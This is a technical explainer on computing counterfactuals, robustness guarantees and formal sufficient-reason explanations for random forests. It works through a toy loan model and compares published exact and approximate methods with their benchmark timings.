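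Adding up each feature's changes over all trees makes this worse. If the total keeps the signs of the changes, Trees A and B contribute +5 and −5 for Z's debt, which cancel as if debt did not matter. If 50 trees each need the same rise of 3 in income, the total is 150, although a single rise of 3 would satisfy them all. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025) gave a simplified ExMatrix chart with one total per feature to an expert group that the UK's medicines regulator had convened. The chart was for a forest that predicts heart attacks. For one high-risk patient, its suggested changes included removing a history of angina and lowering the patient's age. The experts objected that some of these features cannot be changed, and that changing only the others might not alter the prediction.

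Soft voting further weakens the link between the smallest changes and the forest's prediction. ExMatrix looks for a leaf with a different majority class, but a tree that goes from a 51% probability of denial to 49% barely changes the forest's average. Moving from a leaf with 95% denials to one with 55% would change the average twenty times as much, yet the list omits this move because denial is the majority class in both leaves. The credit forest's depth limit makes such mixed leaves likely.

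The smallest change puts the applicant at the edge of the new rule. Tolomei and colleagues move each value past the threshold by a small fixed tolerance on a standardised scale, though too large a tolerance could overshoot a narrow interval. Amoukou and Brunel (2022), in *Rethinking Counterfactual Explanations as Local and Regional Counterfactual Policies*, argue that a range is better than a point because people often don't carry out a recommended change exactly. In their example, a 20-year-old who earns 35,000 and works 25 hours a week is refused a loan. The advice is to reach a salary between 40,000 and 50,000 and work between 35 and 50 hours, with everything else unchanged. Their method picks ranges in which the decision changes with high probability, so it tolerates small deviations but doesn't guarantee the result. For a single tree, the rule box already provides such a range. Z could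 be told that Tree B approves any debt of at most 25, rather than to cut the debt by exactly 5.

### Plotting the forest's output

Another way to study sensitivity is to vary one feature, hold the others fixed and plot the forest's output. For X's income, one of the three trees approves at incomes up to 38, two approve between 38 and 45, and all three approve above 45. The vote does not change at 60, so the plot avoids the mistake of counting thresholds off the active path. It also gives the forest's vote at each income, which the list of smallest changes does not.

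But the plot doesn't identify the trees behind each step, and it can hide rule switches. As Y's debt falls past 25, Tree B changes its rule, but the line stays flat because both rules approve. The plot also depends on which values the program tries. Collaris and colleagues used evenly spaced values. With incomes of 0, 10, 20 and so on, the last step in X's plot would appear somewhere between 40 and 50. Using the forest's thresholds avoids this problem. The loan forest's three income thresholds create four intervals, and the output is constant within each, so one prediction per interval gives the exact curve.

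A more serious limit is that the plot varies only one feature at a time. Tree B approves W at every income with debt held at 20, and at every debt with income held at 70. Both of its plots are therefore flat, yet it denies an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 26. The distance to the denying rule's box accounts for this combination because it allows both features to change.

Collaris and colleagues met the problem in practice at a Dutch insurer, which used a model of 100 forests with 500 trees each to detect fraud among about 40,000 sick leave policies. Most of the plots for individual policies were almost flat, and no feature had a significant effect on the prediction by itself. With 50,000 trees, some thresholds probably lay very close to each policy's values, so the smallest feature changes that switched a rule would have been tiny, even though the model's score hardly moved.

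## How far features must move before the forest's prediction changes

The flip distance is the smallest change to an applicant's features that makes the whole forest predict a different class. A counterfactual is a changed version of an instance that gets a different prediction, so the flip distance is the distance to the nearest counterfactual. The flip distance comes closest to what the Court of Justice of the EU suggested telling customers, which is how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

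Applicant X has an income of 48 and a debt of 20, and all three trees approve, so the forest denies X only if at least two trees switch. Tree C switches at an income of 45 (a range-normalised change of 0.03), Tree B at a debt just above 25 (0.05) and Tree A at an income of 38 (0.10). If only Tree B or only Tree C switches, the vote is still two to one for approval. If both switch, the forest denies X, at a total change of 0.08. Lowering income to 38 also produces a denial, because it switches both Tree A and Tree C, but this is a larger change of 0.10. The flip distance is therefore 0.08, which differs from all three per-tree distances.

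The per-tree distances set a lower limit on the flip distance. If k of the agreeing trees have to change their votes, the flip distance is at least the kth smallest of their distances, because each tree will not switch until the features move at least that tree's distance. For X, k is 2 and the limit is 0.05. The flip distance also depends on the vote margin. Applicant Z has the same income as X, 48, but a debt of 30. Tree C is 0.03 from denying either applicant, but Tree B already denies Z, so Tree C's switch is enough to flip the forest's prediction for Z, and Z's flip distance is 0.03.

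Soft voting can give a different flip distance for the same trees. In the earlier soft-voting example, Tree B's switch alone turned X's approval into a denial, so the flip distance is only 0.05.

### Which change counts as smallest

The loan forest denies applicants in three boxes: incomes of at most 38; incomes above 38 and up to 45 with debts above 25; and incomes above 45 and up to 60 with debts above 35. The smallest change that flips the prediction for X moves it to the nearest point in one of these boxes.

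| Changed version of X | Total change | Largest single change | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 38, debt 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Income 45, debt just above 25 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Income 48, debt just above 35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |

Changing both features is the best of the three options by total change, largest single change, and straight-line distance (about 0.06). It is the worst by number of features changed. The other two options, an income of 38 and a debt above 35, tie on that measure, so a program that uses it needs another criterion to choose between them.

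Weighting the features can also change the answer. If one point of debt counts for more than 1.4 points of income, lowering income alone becomes the smallest weighted change, since 3 + 5 × 1.4 = 10. The choice of measure should probably depend on the purpose. Total change is a rough measure of effort, while the largest single change suits measurement error, where every value may be slightly off at once. Minimizing the number of changed features gives the shortest explanation.

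### Why the search is hard

Checking every leaf is enough for a single tree, but a forest's prediction depends on the combination of leaves, and 100 trees with 32 leaves each have 32^100 combinations. No input can reach most of these because their conditions contradict each other, but many remain. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, counted the reachable combinations in forests of fully grown trees on several small datasets and found more than a million with only a handful of trees.

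Finding the smallest feature change that alters a forest's prediction is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every forest would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have none known. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada cite proofs that start from two other hard problems, but a simpler proof starts from a logic puzzle with m clauses, each requiring at least one of three yes-or-no conditions to hold. Each clause becomes a small tree that approves if at least one of its conditions holds, and another m − 1 trees always deny. Approval takes m of the 2m − 1 votes, so the forest approves only inputs that satisfy every clause. Finding any approved input, not just the nearest, therefore solves the puzzle, and solving such puzzles is NP-hard.

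This is a statement about the worst case. Forests trained on real data can be much easier, and every exact method relies on that.

### Approximate searches

Feature tweaking, which Tolomei and colleagues published in 2017, works through the trees one at a time:

1. It takes each tree that voted for the current class.
2. For each path in that tree that leads to the desired class, it moves the features on the path just past their thresholds.
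3. It runs the whole forest on the changed instance and discards the change if the prediction stays the same.
4. It returns the cheapest change that remains.

For X, the paths to denial in Trees B and C fail at the third step because each changes only one vote. Tree A's path to an income of 38 succeeds, so the method returns a change of 0.10. It cannot find the smaller change of 0.08, which combines conditions from Trees B and C.

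The published formula also moves every feature on a path to its threshold, even one that already meets its condition. Tree A's other denying path requires an income above 38 and a debt above 35. The income already meets its condition, so raising the debt to just above 35 would be enough, a change of 0.15. The formula also moves the income to just above 38, which brings the total change to 0.25.

In a large forest, the more serious problem is that the method may return nothing. If 90 of 100 trees approve, at least 40 of them have to change their votes, and a point that only just satisfies one path of one tree often won't change that many. Tolomei and colleagues tested the method on low-quality advertisements at Yahoo, using a forest of 1,000 trees and 45 features. It found a change that flipped the prediction for 58.5% of the ads when it moved values 0.01 standard deviations past each threshold,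 and for 77.4% at 0.5 standard deviations. At a full standard deviation, the share fell to 63.2%.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's shortcut is to search only "live" regions, the common boxes that contain at least one known case. Before any query, their method sends every case in the dataset through the forest and stores its common box and prediction. For a new instance, it finds the closest stored box with the desired prediction and moves the instance to the nearest edge of that box. There are at most as many boxes as cases, so the search is fast, taking less than a second on a laptop for a million boxes with 100 features. The method always returns a valid counterfactual if any stored case has the desired prediction.

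The live-region method can return a counterfactual that is farther away than the nearest one. For example, it would miss X's nearest counterfactual if no past applicant had an income between 38 and 45 and a debt between 25 and 35. In Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's tests with 100 fully grown trees, the true minimum distance was about half the live-region distance on breast cancer data and about a tenth of it on spam emails.

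### Exact searches with a solver

An exact method has to consider all the trees together. OCEAN (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) formulates the problem as a mixed-integer program for a general-purpose solver. A yes-or-no variable records which branch the counterfactual takes at each split in each tree, and linear constraints tie these variables to the feature values and the class scores. The solver first lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, as if an applicant could be half in one leaf and half in another. Solving this easier problem gives a lower limit on the change. The solver then fixes variables one by one and abandons any combination of fixed values whose lower limit exceeds the smallest change found so far.

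MACE, from 2020, instead runs a logic solver repeatedly to check whether any counterfactual satisfies given conditions. Raevskaya and Lehtonen's 2025 method uses a related approach called MaxSAT. Some logical statements must hold, such as "exactly one leaf per tree is active" and "most trees predict denial". Others can be false, but each false one adds a penalty, and the solver minimises the total. For X, the statement "income is above 45" has a penalty of 3 and "income is above 38" has a penalty of 7. An income of 38 makes both false, so the total penalty is 10, which equals the distance moved.

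CPCF, which Khouna and colleagues introduced in May 2026, uses constraint programming. A constraint solver keeps a list of the values each variable can still take and deletes values that cannot be part of a solution. CPCF exploits the fact that a forest cannot distinguish two incomes that lie between the same neighbouring thresholds. It therefore replaces each numerical feature with the number of an interval. The loan forest's thresholds create these intervals, with X's cost of reaching each one in brackets:

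| Feature | Interval 0 | Interval 1 | Interval 2 | Interval 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | at most 38 (10) | above 38, at most 45 (3) | above 45, at most 60 (0) | above 60 (12) |
| Debt | at most 25 (0) | above 25, at most 35 (5) | above 35 (15) | none |

Each leaf has a yes-or-no variable, and exactly one leaf per tree must be active. The interval numbers must agree with each active leaf's path. For example, Tree C's denying leaf requires an income interval of at most 1, and its approving leaf requires at least 2. The solver adds up the active leaves' scores for each class and requires the desired class to win by a small margin. This works for hard voting, soft voting and boosted trees, which differ only in their scores. The solver minimizes the sum of the costs in the table, optionally weighted by feature.

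Suppose the solver has found the denial at an income of 38, which is at distance 10, and searches for a closer one. It can rule out income intervals 0 and 3 and debt interval 2, because moving into any one of them already takes a distance of at least 10. The remaining incomes are above 38 and the remaining debts are at most 35, so Tree A must approve. A denial then requires both Tree B and Tree C to deny, which happens only in income interval 1 and debt interval 1, at distance 8. No other combination is left, so the solver has proved that 8 is the minimum.

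Switching CPCF to another distance changes only the penalties it assigns to feature changes. It squares them for straight-line distance and sets every nonzero penalty to 1 when counting changed features. OCEAN's program becomes quadratic for straight-line distance, which makes it harder to solve.

### Searching an index of boxes

Solvers start again for every applicant, whereas the method in *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) does most of its computation once, before the first query. It divides the whole feature space into boxes in which the forest's prediction is constant. These boxes can be larger than common boxes because the trees' active rules can change inside one as long as the forest's prediction stays the same. The loan forest has ten common boxes, but six constant-prediction boxes are enough to cover its feature space, three that deny and three that approve.

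The program then builds a search tree for each class. Each leaf of the search tree stores a few boxes with that prediction, and each node stores a bounding box, the smallest box that encloses all the boxes below it. An applicant's distance to a bounding box is a lower limit on the distance to any box inside it.

To find X's nearest denial, suppose the search tree has one leaf with the box for incomes of at most 38 and another leaf with the other two denying boxes. The search goes as follows, with distances in total points:

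1. The program calculates the lower limit for each leaf. It is 10 for the leaf with the single box. The other leaf's bounding box covers incomes from 38 to 60 and debts above 25, so its lower limit is 5.
2. It opens the leaf with the lower limit of 5 and measures the exact distances to its two boxes, which are 8 and 15. The best answer so far is 8.
3. The remaining leaf has a lower limit of 10. Nothing in it can beat 8, so the search stops without opening it.
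4. It moves X to the nearest point of the winning box, an income of 45 and a debt just above 25.

This saves a lot of computation when there are millions of boxes. On a diabetes dataset, the search trees had about 4.5 million nodes and took up 3.2 gigabytes, but an average query visited only about 700 nodes.

### How the methods compare

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal compared exact and approximate methods on five datasets, using scikit-learn forests of 100 trees with a depth of at most 5. They trained each forest with five random seeds and requested 1,000 counterfactuals per forest. The queries came from held-out data, with random points added when there were too few. Besides feature tweaking and live regions, they tested DiCE, which samples changed instances without using the model's internal structure, and EECE (2025), which improves on feature tweaking and adds live regions as a fallback.

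In the table, the columns for distance show how many times the minimal change each method's average answer required.

| Dataset | Feature tweaking: no valid answer | Feature tweaking: distance | Live regions: distance | DiCE: distance | EECE: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 93% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Recidivism | 41% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Credit risk | 63% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
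| Diabetes | 79% | 3.2 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Seeds | 79% | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 |

Feature tweaking looks better than it is because its distances exclude the queries on which it failed. DiCE also failed on 1% to 17% of queries. The approximate methods came close to the minimum distance on the recidivism and credit data, where every feature is categorical or binary and there are few ways to change an instance.

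The features in the breast cancer data are cell measurements scored from 1 to 10. In one case, the minimal change that altered the forest's prediction lowered four measurements by one point each. Feature tweaking lowered only two of those four, and the prediction stayed the same. The live-region answer took 13 points of change in total, 8 of them from lowering a single measurement from 10 to 2.

The failure rate on this dataset conflicts with an earlier result by Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, who found that feature tweaking succeeded on all of their breast cancer queries, though they tried only ten and grew their trees fully. Tree depth doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Khouna, Ferry and Vidal saw failure rates of 93% to 94% at every depth from 2 to 7. The two teams may have used different tolerances or implementations.

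OCEAN and the box index both always found the true minimum, so they differ only in time.

| Dataset | Box index: preparation | Box index: per query | OCEAN: per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 557 s | 45 ms | 1.1 s |
| Recidivism | 0.2 s | 1 ms | 0.6 s |
| Credit risk | 0.9 s | 18 ms | 1.3 s |
| Diabetes | 467 s | 32 ms | 43 s |
| Seeds | 120 s | 9 ms | 5.1 s |

The index saves time overall only if there are enough queries to make up for the preparation. On the breast cancer data, preparation took about nine minutes, which takes roughly 500 queries to make up. On the diabetes data, 11 queries are enough. A bank that retrains its forest every week and explains only a few decisions might be better off with a solver.

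Preparation gets slower as forests grow, taking 6,633 seconds (nearly two hours) for 1,000 trees of depth 10 on the breast cancer data. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal therefore added a budgeted version that stops after finding a set number of boxes with a proven constant prediction and keeps the rest of the space as unresolved boxes. For each query, it finds the distance U to the nearest proven box with the desired class and the distance L to the nearest unresolved box. If U is at most L, then U is the true minimum distance to the desired class, because no unresolved box is closer. Otherwise the true minimum lies between L and U. For example, if U is 0.12 and L is 0.09, U exceeds the true minimum by at most 0.03.

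With a budget of a million boxes, preparation time on that forest fell by 97.3% to 180 seconds, and every answer in the experiments was proved optimal. With a budget of 10,000 boxes on the diabetes data, at most 1% of the answers were proved optimal, and the average change found was about 1.7 times the minimum. The budgeted version can also take longer to prepare. On the credit data with 1,000 trees, it took 43 seconds, while the full version took 11.

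Khouna and colleagues compared the solvers on ten datasets, with 250 queries per dataset and setting and a limit of 900 seconds each. MaxSAT was best for forests with hard voting, where the vote is a simple count. It did poorly with soft voting, because sums of probabilities need much larger logical encodings. CPCF was best for soft voting and for XGBoost. For soft-voting forests of 100 trees of depth 5, its median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across the datasets, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 for OCEAN. These times include setting up the problem, and without that step the two were about equally fast. CPCF also tended to find a nearly minimal answer earlier, which helps if the search has to stop early.

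These results are for fairly shallow trees, whereas scikit-learn's default forests have no depth limit. When Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada grew their trees fully, OCEAN took more than 500 seconds on five of eight datasets. The newer exact methods may do better, but their main experiments only went to a depth of 8 for CPCF and 12 for the box index.

### Whether the smallest change is realistic

The smallest change that produces the desired prediction can describe a person with a very unlikely combination of features. The nearest point with that prediction may lie in a part of the feature space with no training cases, where there is little reason to trust the forest's prediction.

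Khouna and colleagues checked how often this happens, using an isolation forest to judge whether an answer is plausible. An isolation forest splits the training data at random until most cases are alone. Unusual cases tend to end up alone after only a few splits, so a short average path marks an outlier. Khouna and colleagues trained the forest on the training cases of the desired class and set the cutoff so that it rejected 10% of them. By that standard, the share of CPCF's unconstrained answers that were plausible ranged from 18% for seeds to 96% for census incomes, with breast cancer second lowest at 22%.

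The fix is to add the isolation forest to the problem. CPCF models the counterfactual's path through each isolation tree with the same kind of leaf variables as before, and requires the average path to be long enough. All the counterfactuals then pass the test, but only because the same isolation forest is used for both the constraint and the test, so this doesn't show that a loan officer would find them realistic. The median time rose by a factor of 2.4 to 11, to between 9 and 43 seconds. The constraint also rules out some of the nearest points, so the recommended change can get larger but never smaller.

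Live regions help avoid unrealistic answers because each box contains a real case. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada see this as a reason to prefer them even to a true minimum. But the method returns the nearest edge of the box, which can be far from the real case inside because a box can be long in some directions. An applicant at the edge may have a combination of values that no past applicant came near.

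Both exact approaches can also rule out changes that a person cannot make. CPCF can fix a feature such as age or allow it only to rise, while the box index can exclude boxes in advance or penalize certain changes so heavily that the search avoids them. Even a realistic minimal change stops at the boundary, where a small deviation can reverse the new prediction. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, therefore look for whole regions of counterfactuals.

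### Robustness verification

Security researchers also study this distance. An applicant wants to know the smallest change that would alter a decision, while the operator of a fraud detector wants to be sure that no small change would. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) uses a standard definition, in which a model is ε-robust at an instance if no change of size ε or less alters its prediction. Researchers most often measure size by the largest change in any one feature. X's flip distance is 0.05 on that measure, so the loan forest is robust at X to changes of up to 0.05 in both features at once, but some changes just over 0.05 alter its prediction.

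Checking robustness for a given ε may be much easier than finding the exact flip distance because it only requires a yes-or-no answer. It is still hard in the worst case, since a fast check for every ε could be used to narrow down the flip distance by binary search.

An approximate search that finds no counterfactual within ε doesn't prove that none exists. Feature tweaking found no counterfactual for 93% of the breast cancer queries, though they all had one, so its failures are not evidence of robustness. A proof requires either an exact search or a lower limit on the flip distance that is above ε. The per-tree distances give a lower limit with little computation, but it may be below ε even when the flip distance is above it. For X, whose flip distance is 0.08, the limit of 0.05 rules out a denial within a total change of 0.04 but not within 0.06.

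Gerlach and colleagues measured how long exact checking takes for forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths from 3 to 9, using an open-source solver and a mixed-integer formulation from 2016. Solving time rose exponentially, or at least as a steep polynomial, with both depth and number of trees. For each forest, they also looked for the size of feature change that would overturn about 10% of its correct predictions. On census, credit and fraud data, smaller changes were enough when the trees were deeper. Once a forest had enough trees, adding more hardly affected this size. They suggest estimating it on a forest with a tenth of the trees, which cut the solving time by a factor of 10 to more than 1,000.

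Real forests can be very robust in this sense. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (November 2026) tested a random forest and an XGBoost model that detect malicious network traffic against attackers who could alter traffic features within set limits. The first attack tried only the two ends of each feature's allowed interval and could miss thresholds between them, so the researchers added a search that uses the trees' thresholds. At the largest limit, the forest still detected 99.3% of the altered attacks. An exact solution by mixed-integer programming confirmed that this robustness was not a product of weak attacks. The result holds only for the allowed changes and doesn't explain why the trees were so robust.

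### Sensitivity of the whole model

Flip distance and robustness describe the forest near one instance. A regulator might instead ask whether changing only race or sex could alter the output for at least one possible applicant. This requires searching the entire feature space, and deciding whether such an applicant exists is also NP-hard. One example is little evidence of how common the problem is, so Naik and colleagues count the regions of feature space where it occurs.

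Cutting every feature at every threshold in the model divides the inputs into regions. A region counts as sensitive if changing only the chosen features, and crossing at most a set number of thresholds, can move the model's output by more than a set amount. In one example, two trees together have two thresholds for each of two features, which makes nine regions. If only the first feature may change, by at most one threshold, and the output has to move by more than 80, only two regions qualify. Their outputs are −15 and 70, and each is the other's witness because moving between them changes the output by 85.

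The same count works for the loan forest if we count changes in the prediction instead of changes in the output. Crossing one income threshold changes the prediction for applicants in six of the forest's 12 regions, and crossing one debt threshold changes it in four, so by this measure the forest is more sensitive to income. Z's region is in both groups, but X's is in neither, because no single crossing changes X's prediction to denial. A model with few sensitive regions can therefore still have applicants with short flip distances, if the flip requires changes in two features.

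The count also gives every region the same weight, regardless of its size or how many people are in it. In the loan forest, the region with incomes from 38 to 45 and debts from 25 to 35 counts as much as the one with incomes above 60 and debts above 35, which is 37 times as large. A low count therefore doesn't mean that few people are affected.

Counting is harder than finding one example, so Naik and colleagues' program XCount estimates the count. In their tests, it was set to come within 10% of the true count with 90% confidence, and about 99% of the results they could check were within 10%. They ran it on 3,194 problems with boosted models of 10 to 100 trees and depths of 3 to 6. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, it solved 1,552, while the best existing tool solved 721. It solved fewer than half the problems when the model had more than about 400 thresholds, and a forest of 100 trees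 of depth 5 can have up to 3,100.

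## How far features can move with the prediction guaranteed to stay

Many changes larger than the flip distance leave the prediction unchanged. For example, the forest approves applicant X, who has an income of 48 and a debt of 20. Some changes totaling 9 points would make the forest deny X, but it would still approve X if the debt rose by 15 points or the income by 50. A guaranteed box is a region around the instance, with one interval per feature, in which the forest's prediction provably stays the same.

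A sufficient reason gives less detail. It is a minimal set of features whose present values fix the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, call it an abductive explanation. Let v be the instance and c its prediction. A set S of features is sufficient if

for every input x: if x_i = v_i for all features i in S, the forest predicts c for x.

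S is a sufficient reason if removing any feature from it would break this guarantee. A guaranteed box replaces each condition x_i = v_i with "x_i lies in the interval E_i", where E_i contains v_i. The box is maximal if widening any interval would include an input with a different prediction.

### Guaranteed boxes and common boxes

Applicant Y has an income of 70 and a debt of 27. Trees B and C approve everyone with an income above 60, so no value of debt could change Y's approval, even though two of Y's three active rules have a condition on debt. Neither feature alone guarantees X's approval. If X's income stayed at 48, a debt above 35 would make Trees A and B deny, and if X's debt stayed at 20, an income of 38 would make Trees A and C deny.

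| Applicant | Sufficient reason | Common box | Maximal guaranteed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | income and debt | income above 45, debt at most 25 | income above 45, debt at most 35; or income above 38, debt at most 25 |
| Y | income | income above 60, debt above 25 and at most 35 | income above 60; or income above 45, debt at most 35 |

Every tree keeps its rule throughout the common box, so a common box is always a guaranteed box. It is usually not maximal, though. Y's common box covers 4% of the feature space, while the guaranteed box "income above 60" covers 40%. At an income of 70 and a debt of 90, for example, Tree A applies a rule that denies, but Trees B and C still approve.

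X has exactly two maximal boxes, so how far X's income can fall depends on how far the debt may rise. The income can fall to just above 38 if the debt stays at 25 or less, but only to just above 45 if the debt may rise to 35. The looser limits cannot be combined, because the forest denies an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30.

One of Y's boxes limits debt, although debt isn't part of Y's sufficient reason. In return, the box has a lower income limit, which would matter if Y expected to earn only 50 next year.

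### Conditions that a rule does not need

Y's active rule in Tree B is "debt above 25 and income above 60, approve". The debt condition appears only because Tree B splits on debt first. Tree B predicts approval for any income above 60, whatever the debt. A reader could easily think the rule means Y got the loan partly for owing more than 25. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) uses this kind of redundancy to argue that even single decision trees need explaining, although most people consider them interpretable.

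For one tree, a program can find such conditions quickly. It fixes a chosen set of features and goes down the tree, taking both branches wherever the tree tests any other feature. If every leaf it reaches has the same output, the other features are redundant. With income fixed at 70, the program reaches two leaves of Tree B, both with the output "approve".

This doesn't carry over directly to a forest, because the program would reach several leaves in each tree and would have to determine which combinations of leaves a single applicant can reach.

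### Majority reasons

Audemard and colleagues avoid that difficulty by checking each tree separately. Their majority reason is a minimal set of features whose values fix the votes of at least a quorum of trees. To find one, a program starts with all the features and goes through them in turn, dropping each one if a quorum of trees would still have fixed votes. For Y, dropping debt leaves the votes of Trees B and C fixed, so the majority reason is income alone. LionForests, by contrast, keeps a condition on debt.

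A majority reason guarantees the prediction, but it can include features that the guarantee doesn't need. Suppose one tree approves only debts of at most 25, another approves only debts above 25, and a third approves only incomes above 45. An applicant with an income of 48 gets two votes whatever the debt, so income alone is a sufficient reason. But the debt determines which two trees approve, so the majority reason includes both features.

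Audemard and colleagues' orchid forest has the same property. It accepts an orchid with fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth, in which new shoots spread sideways. This orchid has two sufficient reasons. One is its fragrance and sympodial growth, and the other is its leaves, flower size and sympodial growth. No feature can be dropped from either, although one is longer, so a sufficient reason isn't necessarily the shortest one. The orchid also has three majority reasons, each with three features.

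In their experiments, majority reasons were nevertheless slightly shorter than the sufficient reasons that a solver found. This can happen because the solver stops when removing any feature from its set would lose the guarantee, even if a shorter sufficient reason exists. The shortest sufficient reason is never longer than the shortest majority reason, since every majority reason contains a sufficient reason.

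Finding the shortest majority reason is NP-complete. Audemard and colleagues used a solver that keeps improving its answer until time runs out, and got much shorter explanations than with the other methods. *Using Submodular Optimization to Approximate Minimum-Size Abductive Path Explanations for Tree-Based Models* (Bounia, 2025) shows that a version of the problem based on the trees' paths is also NP-complete, and proposes a greedy method that gets close to the shortest answer without a solver.

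### How a solver proves a guarantee

Izza and Marques-Silva check the whole forest at once with a SAT solver. This is a program that takes statements about yes-or-no variables and either finds values that make them all true or proves that no such values exist. The statements describe a counterexample, meaning an input that shares the chosen features with the instance but gets a different prediction. For an approval in the loan forest, they are as follows:

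1. **Thresholds.** There is one variable for each threshold, such as "income is above 45". Extra statements keep these consistent, for example by requiring an income above 60 to be above 45 as well.
2. **Paths.** Each rule becomes a statement, such as "if debt is above 25 and income is not above 60, Tree B denies".
3. **Vote.** At least two trees must deny. With three trees, this means that in every pair of trees at least one denies.
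4. **Instance.** The features that the explanation keeps have the applicant's values. X's income of 48 becomes "above 45 and not above 60".

Izza and Marques-Silva give each interval between thresholds its own variable, which is equivalent. Either way, the solver needs only the interval that contains X's income, not the exact figure.

For Y, the program first frees debt and keeps income fixed. Trees B and C then approve whatever the debt is, so two denials are impossible. The solver proves that no counterexample exists, and the program drops debt. When the program also frees income, the solver finds an applicant whom the forest denies, so income stays. For X, the solver finds a counterexample when either feature is free, so both stay.

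This takes one solver call per feature, but each call can be hard. Deciding whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason is D^P-complete. The program has to prove that no counterexample exists for the set and that removing any feature would allow one. Known methods take exponential time in the worst case for both proofs. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is even harder.

Forests trained on real data were much easier to explain. Izza and Marques-Silva tested 32 datasets, using forests of 100 trees with depths from 3 to 8. On all but three datasets, an explanation took less than a second on average. The slow cases had many classes. Anchors, which gives no guarantee, took 14 times as long on average and was slower on 96% of the 8,746 instances.

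### Widening values into intervals

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, expand a sufficient reason into a box that gives an interval for each of its features, within which the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same. Their program takes the features in turn and extends each interval up and down, one threshold at a time, as long as the solver finds no counterexample. A forest's prediction can change only at a threshold, so the limits are exact. For models without thresholds, such as a formula for student grades, the program moves in small steps and can stop slightly short of the true limit.

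The order of the features can change the result. If the program starts with X's income, it can lower the income limit to 38 before the solver finds a counterexample, and then it can't raise the debt limit above 25. If it starts with debt, it can raise the debt limit to 35, but then income has to stay above 45. Each order gives one of X's two maximal boxes.

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues also suggest that a program could skip finding a sufficient reason and widen all the features from the start. They state that the features still limited at the end would form a sufficient reason. Y is a counterexample. With debt initially held between 25 and 35, the program can widen income down to 45, and then debt has to stay at 35 or less. Both features end up with limits, although Y's income alone is enough to guarantee the prediction. Finding the sufficient reason first avoids this.

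They tested the method on 38 datasets, using forests of 100 trees with depths from 3 to 10. The table gives averages for some of the datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Features in the sufficient reason | Time for the sufficient reason | Time for the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 4 | 2.2 | 0.05 s | 0.22 s |
| Census incomes | 12 | 5.6 | 0.19 s | 0.40 s |
| German credit | 21 | 12.3 | 0.36 s | 4.20 s |
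| Breast cancer recurrence | 33 | 19.9 | 0.80 s | 144.48 s |
| Spam emails | 57 | 18.9 | 0.15 s | 0.94 s |
| Sonar signals | 60 | 35.9 | 0.11 s | 4.10 s |

A box took an average of 7.11 seconds over all datasets, or about 3.4 seconds without the breast cancer recurrence data. On 21 of the datasets, it took less than a second.

### The most general explanation

Since widening can end in different boxes, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, look for the largest one. They measure a box by multiplying the shares of each feature's range that it covers. One solver proposes the largest box that contains the instance and that no known counterexample rules out. Another solver looks for a counterexample inside it. For X, the search could go like this:

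| Proposed box | Share of feature space | Counterexample | What the next box must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any income, any debt | 100% | income at most 38, debt at most 25 | income above 38 |
| Income above 38 | 62% | income 45 to 60, debt above 35 | debt at most 35 |
| Income above 38, debt at most 35 | 21.7% | income 38 to 45, debt 25 to 35 | income above 45 or debt at most 25 |
| Income above 45, debt at most 35 | 19.25% | none | |

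Each proposed box is the largest still allowed, so the first one without a counterexample is the largest box in which the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same. X's other maximal box covers only 15.5%.

On 12 numerical datasets with hard voting, this gave much larger boxes than widening for some and about the same for others. The average share of the feature space inside the box rose from 5.3% to 18.4% on appendicitis data and from 0.4% to 4.2% on liver data, but only from 9.7% to 9.9% on iris flowers. With the fastest solver, the average time per explanation ranged from 0.14 seconds to 196 seconds, depending on the dataset. The slowest, a wine dataset, needed about 141 proposals per explanation.

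### Does the encoding match the forest?

A proof covers the forest described by the logical statements, which may differ from the one the bank runs. The 2021 method assumes hard voting, and Izza and Marques-Silva changed scikit-learn's forests to vote that way. The 2025 work adds an encoding for weighted voting, which it attributes to scikit-learn. But in its definition, each tree adds a weight only to the class it picks. If three trees give approval probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the weighted vote is 1.2 for approval and 0.9 for denial, so the loan is approved. Scikit-learn averages the approval probabilities to about 0.43, so the loan is denied. An encoding for scikit-learn has to add every class's probability from the leaf reached in each tree. Weighted voting and averaging give the same prediction when all leaves are pure.

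Weighted votes also take longer to check. On a handwriting dataset with ten classes, finding a sufficient reason took 28 seconds on average with weighted votes, compared with 1.1 seconds under hard voting in the 2023 experiments, although the weighted-vote forest had only half as many nodes.

Ties are another source of error. If a forest of four trees denies after a tie but the statements count a tie as approval, the solver can certify a box that contains denied applicants. In 2025, Huang, Izza and colleagues reported bugs in PyXAI, a program that computes formal explanations. One bug concerned the tie-breaking rule, and the response from CRIL, the French laboratory behind PyXAI, includes code for the reported cases. Running the forest on many random points inside a finished box takes little computation and can expose this kind of mistake, though it can't prove the guarantee.

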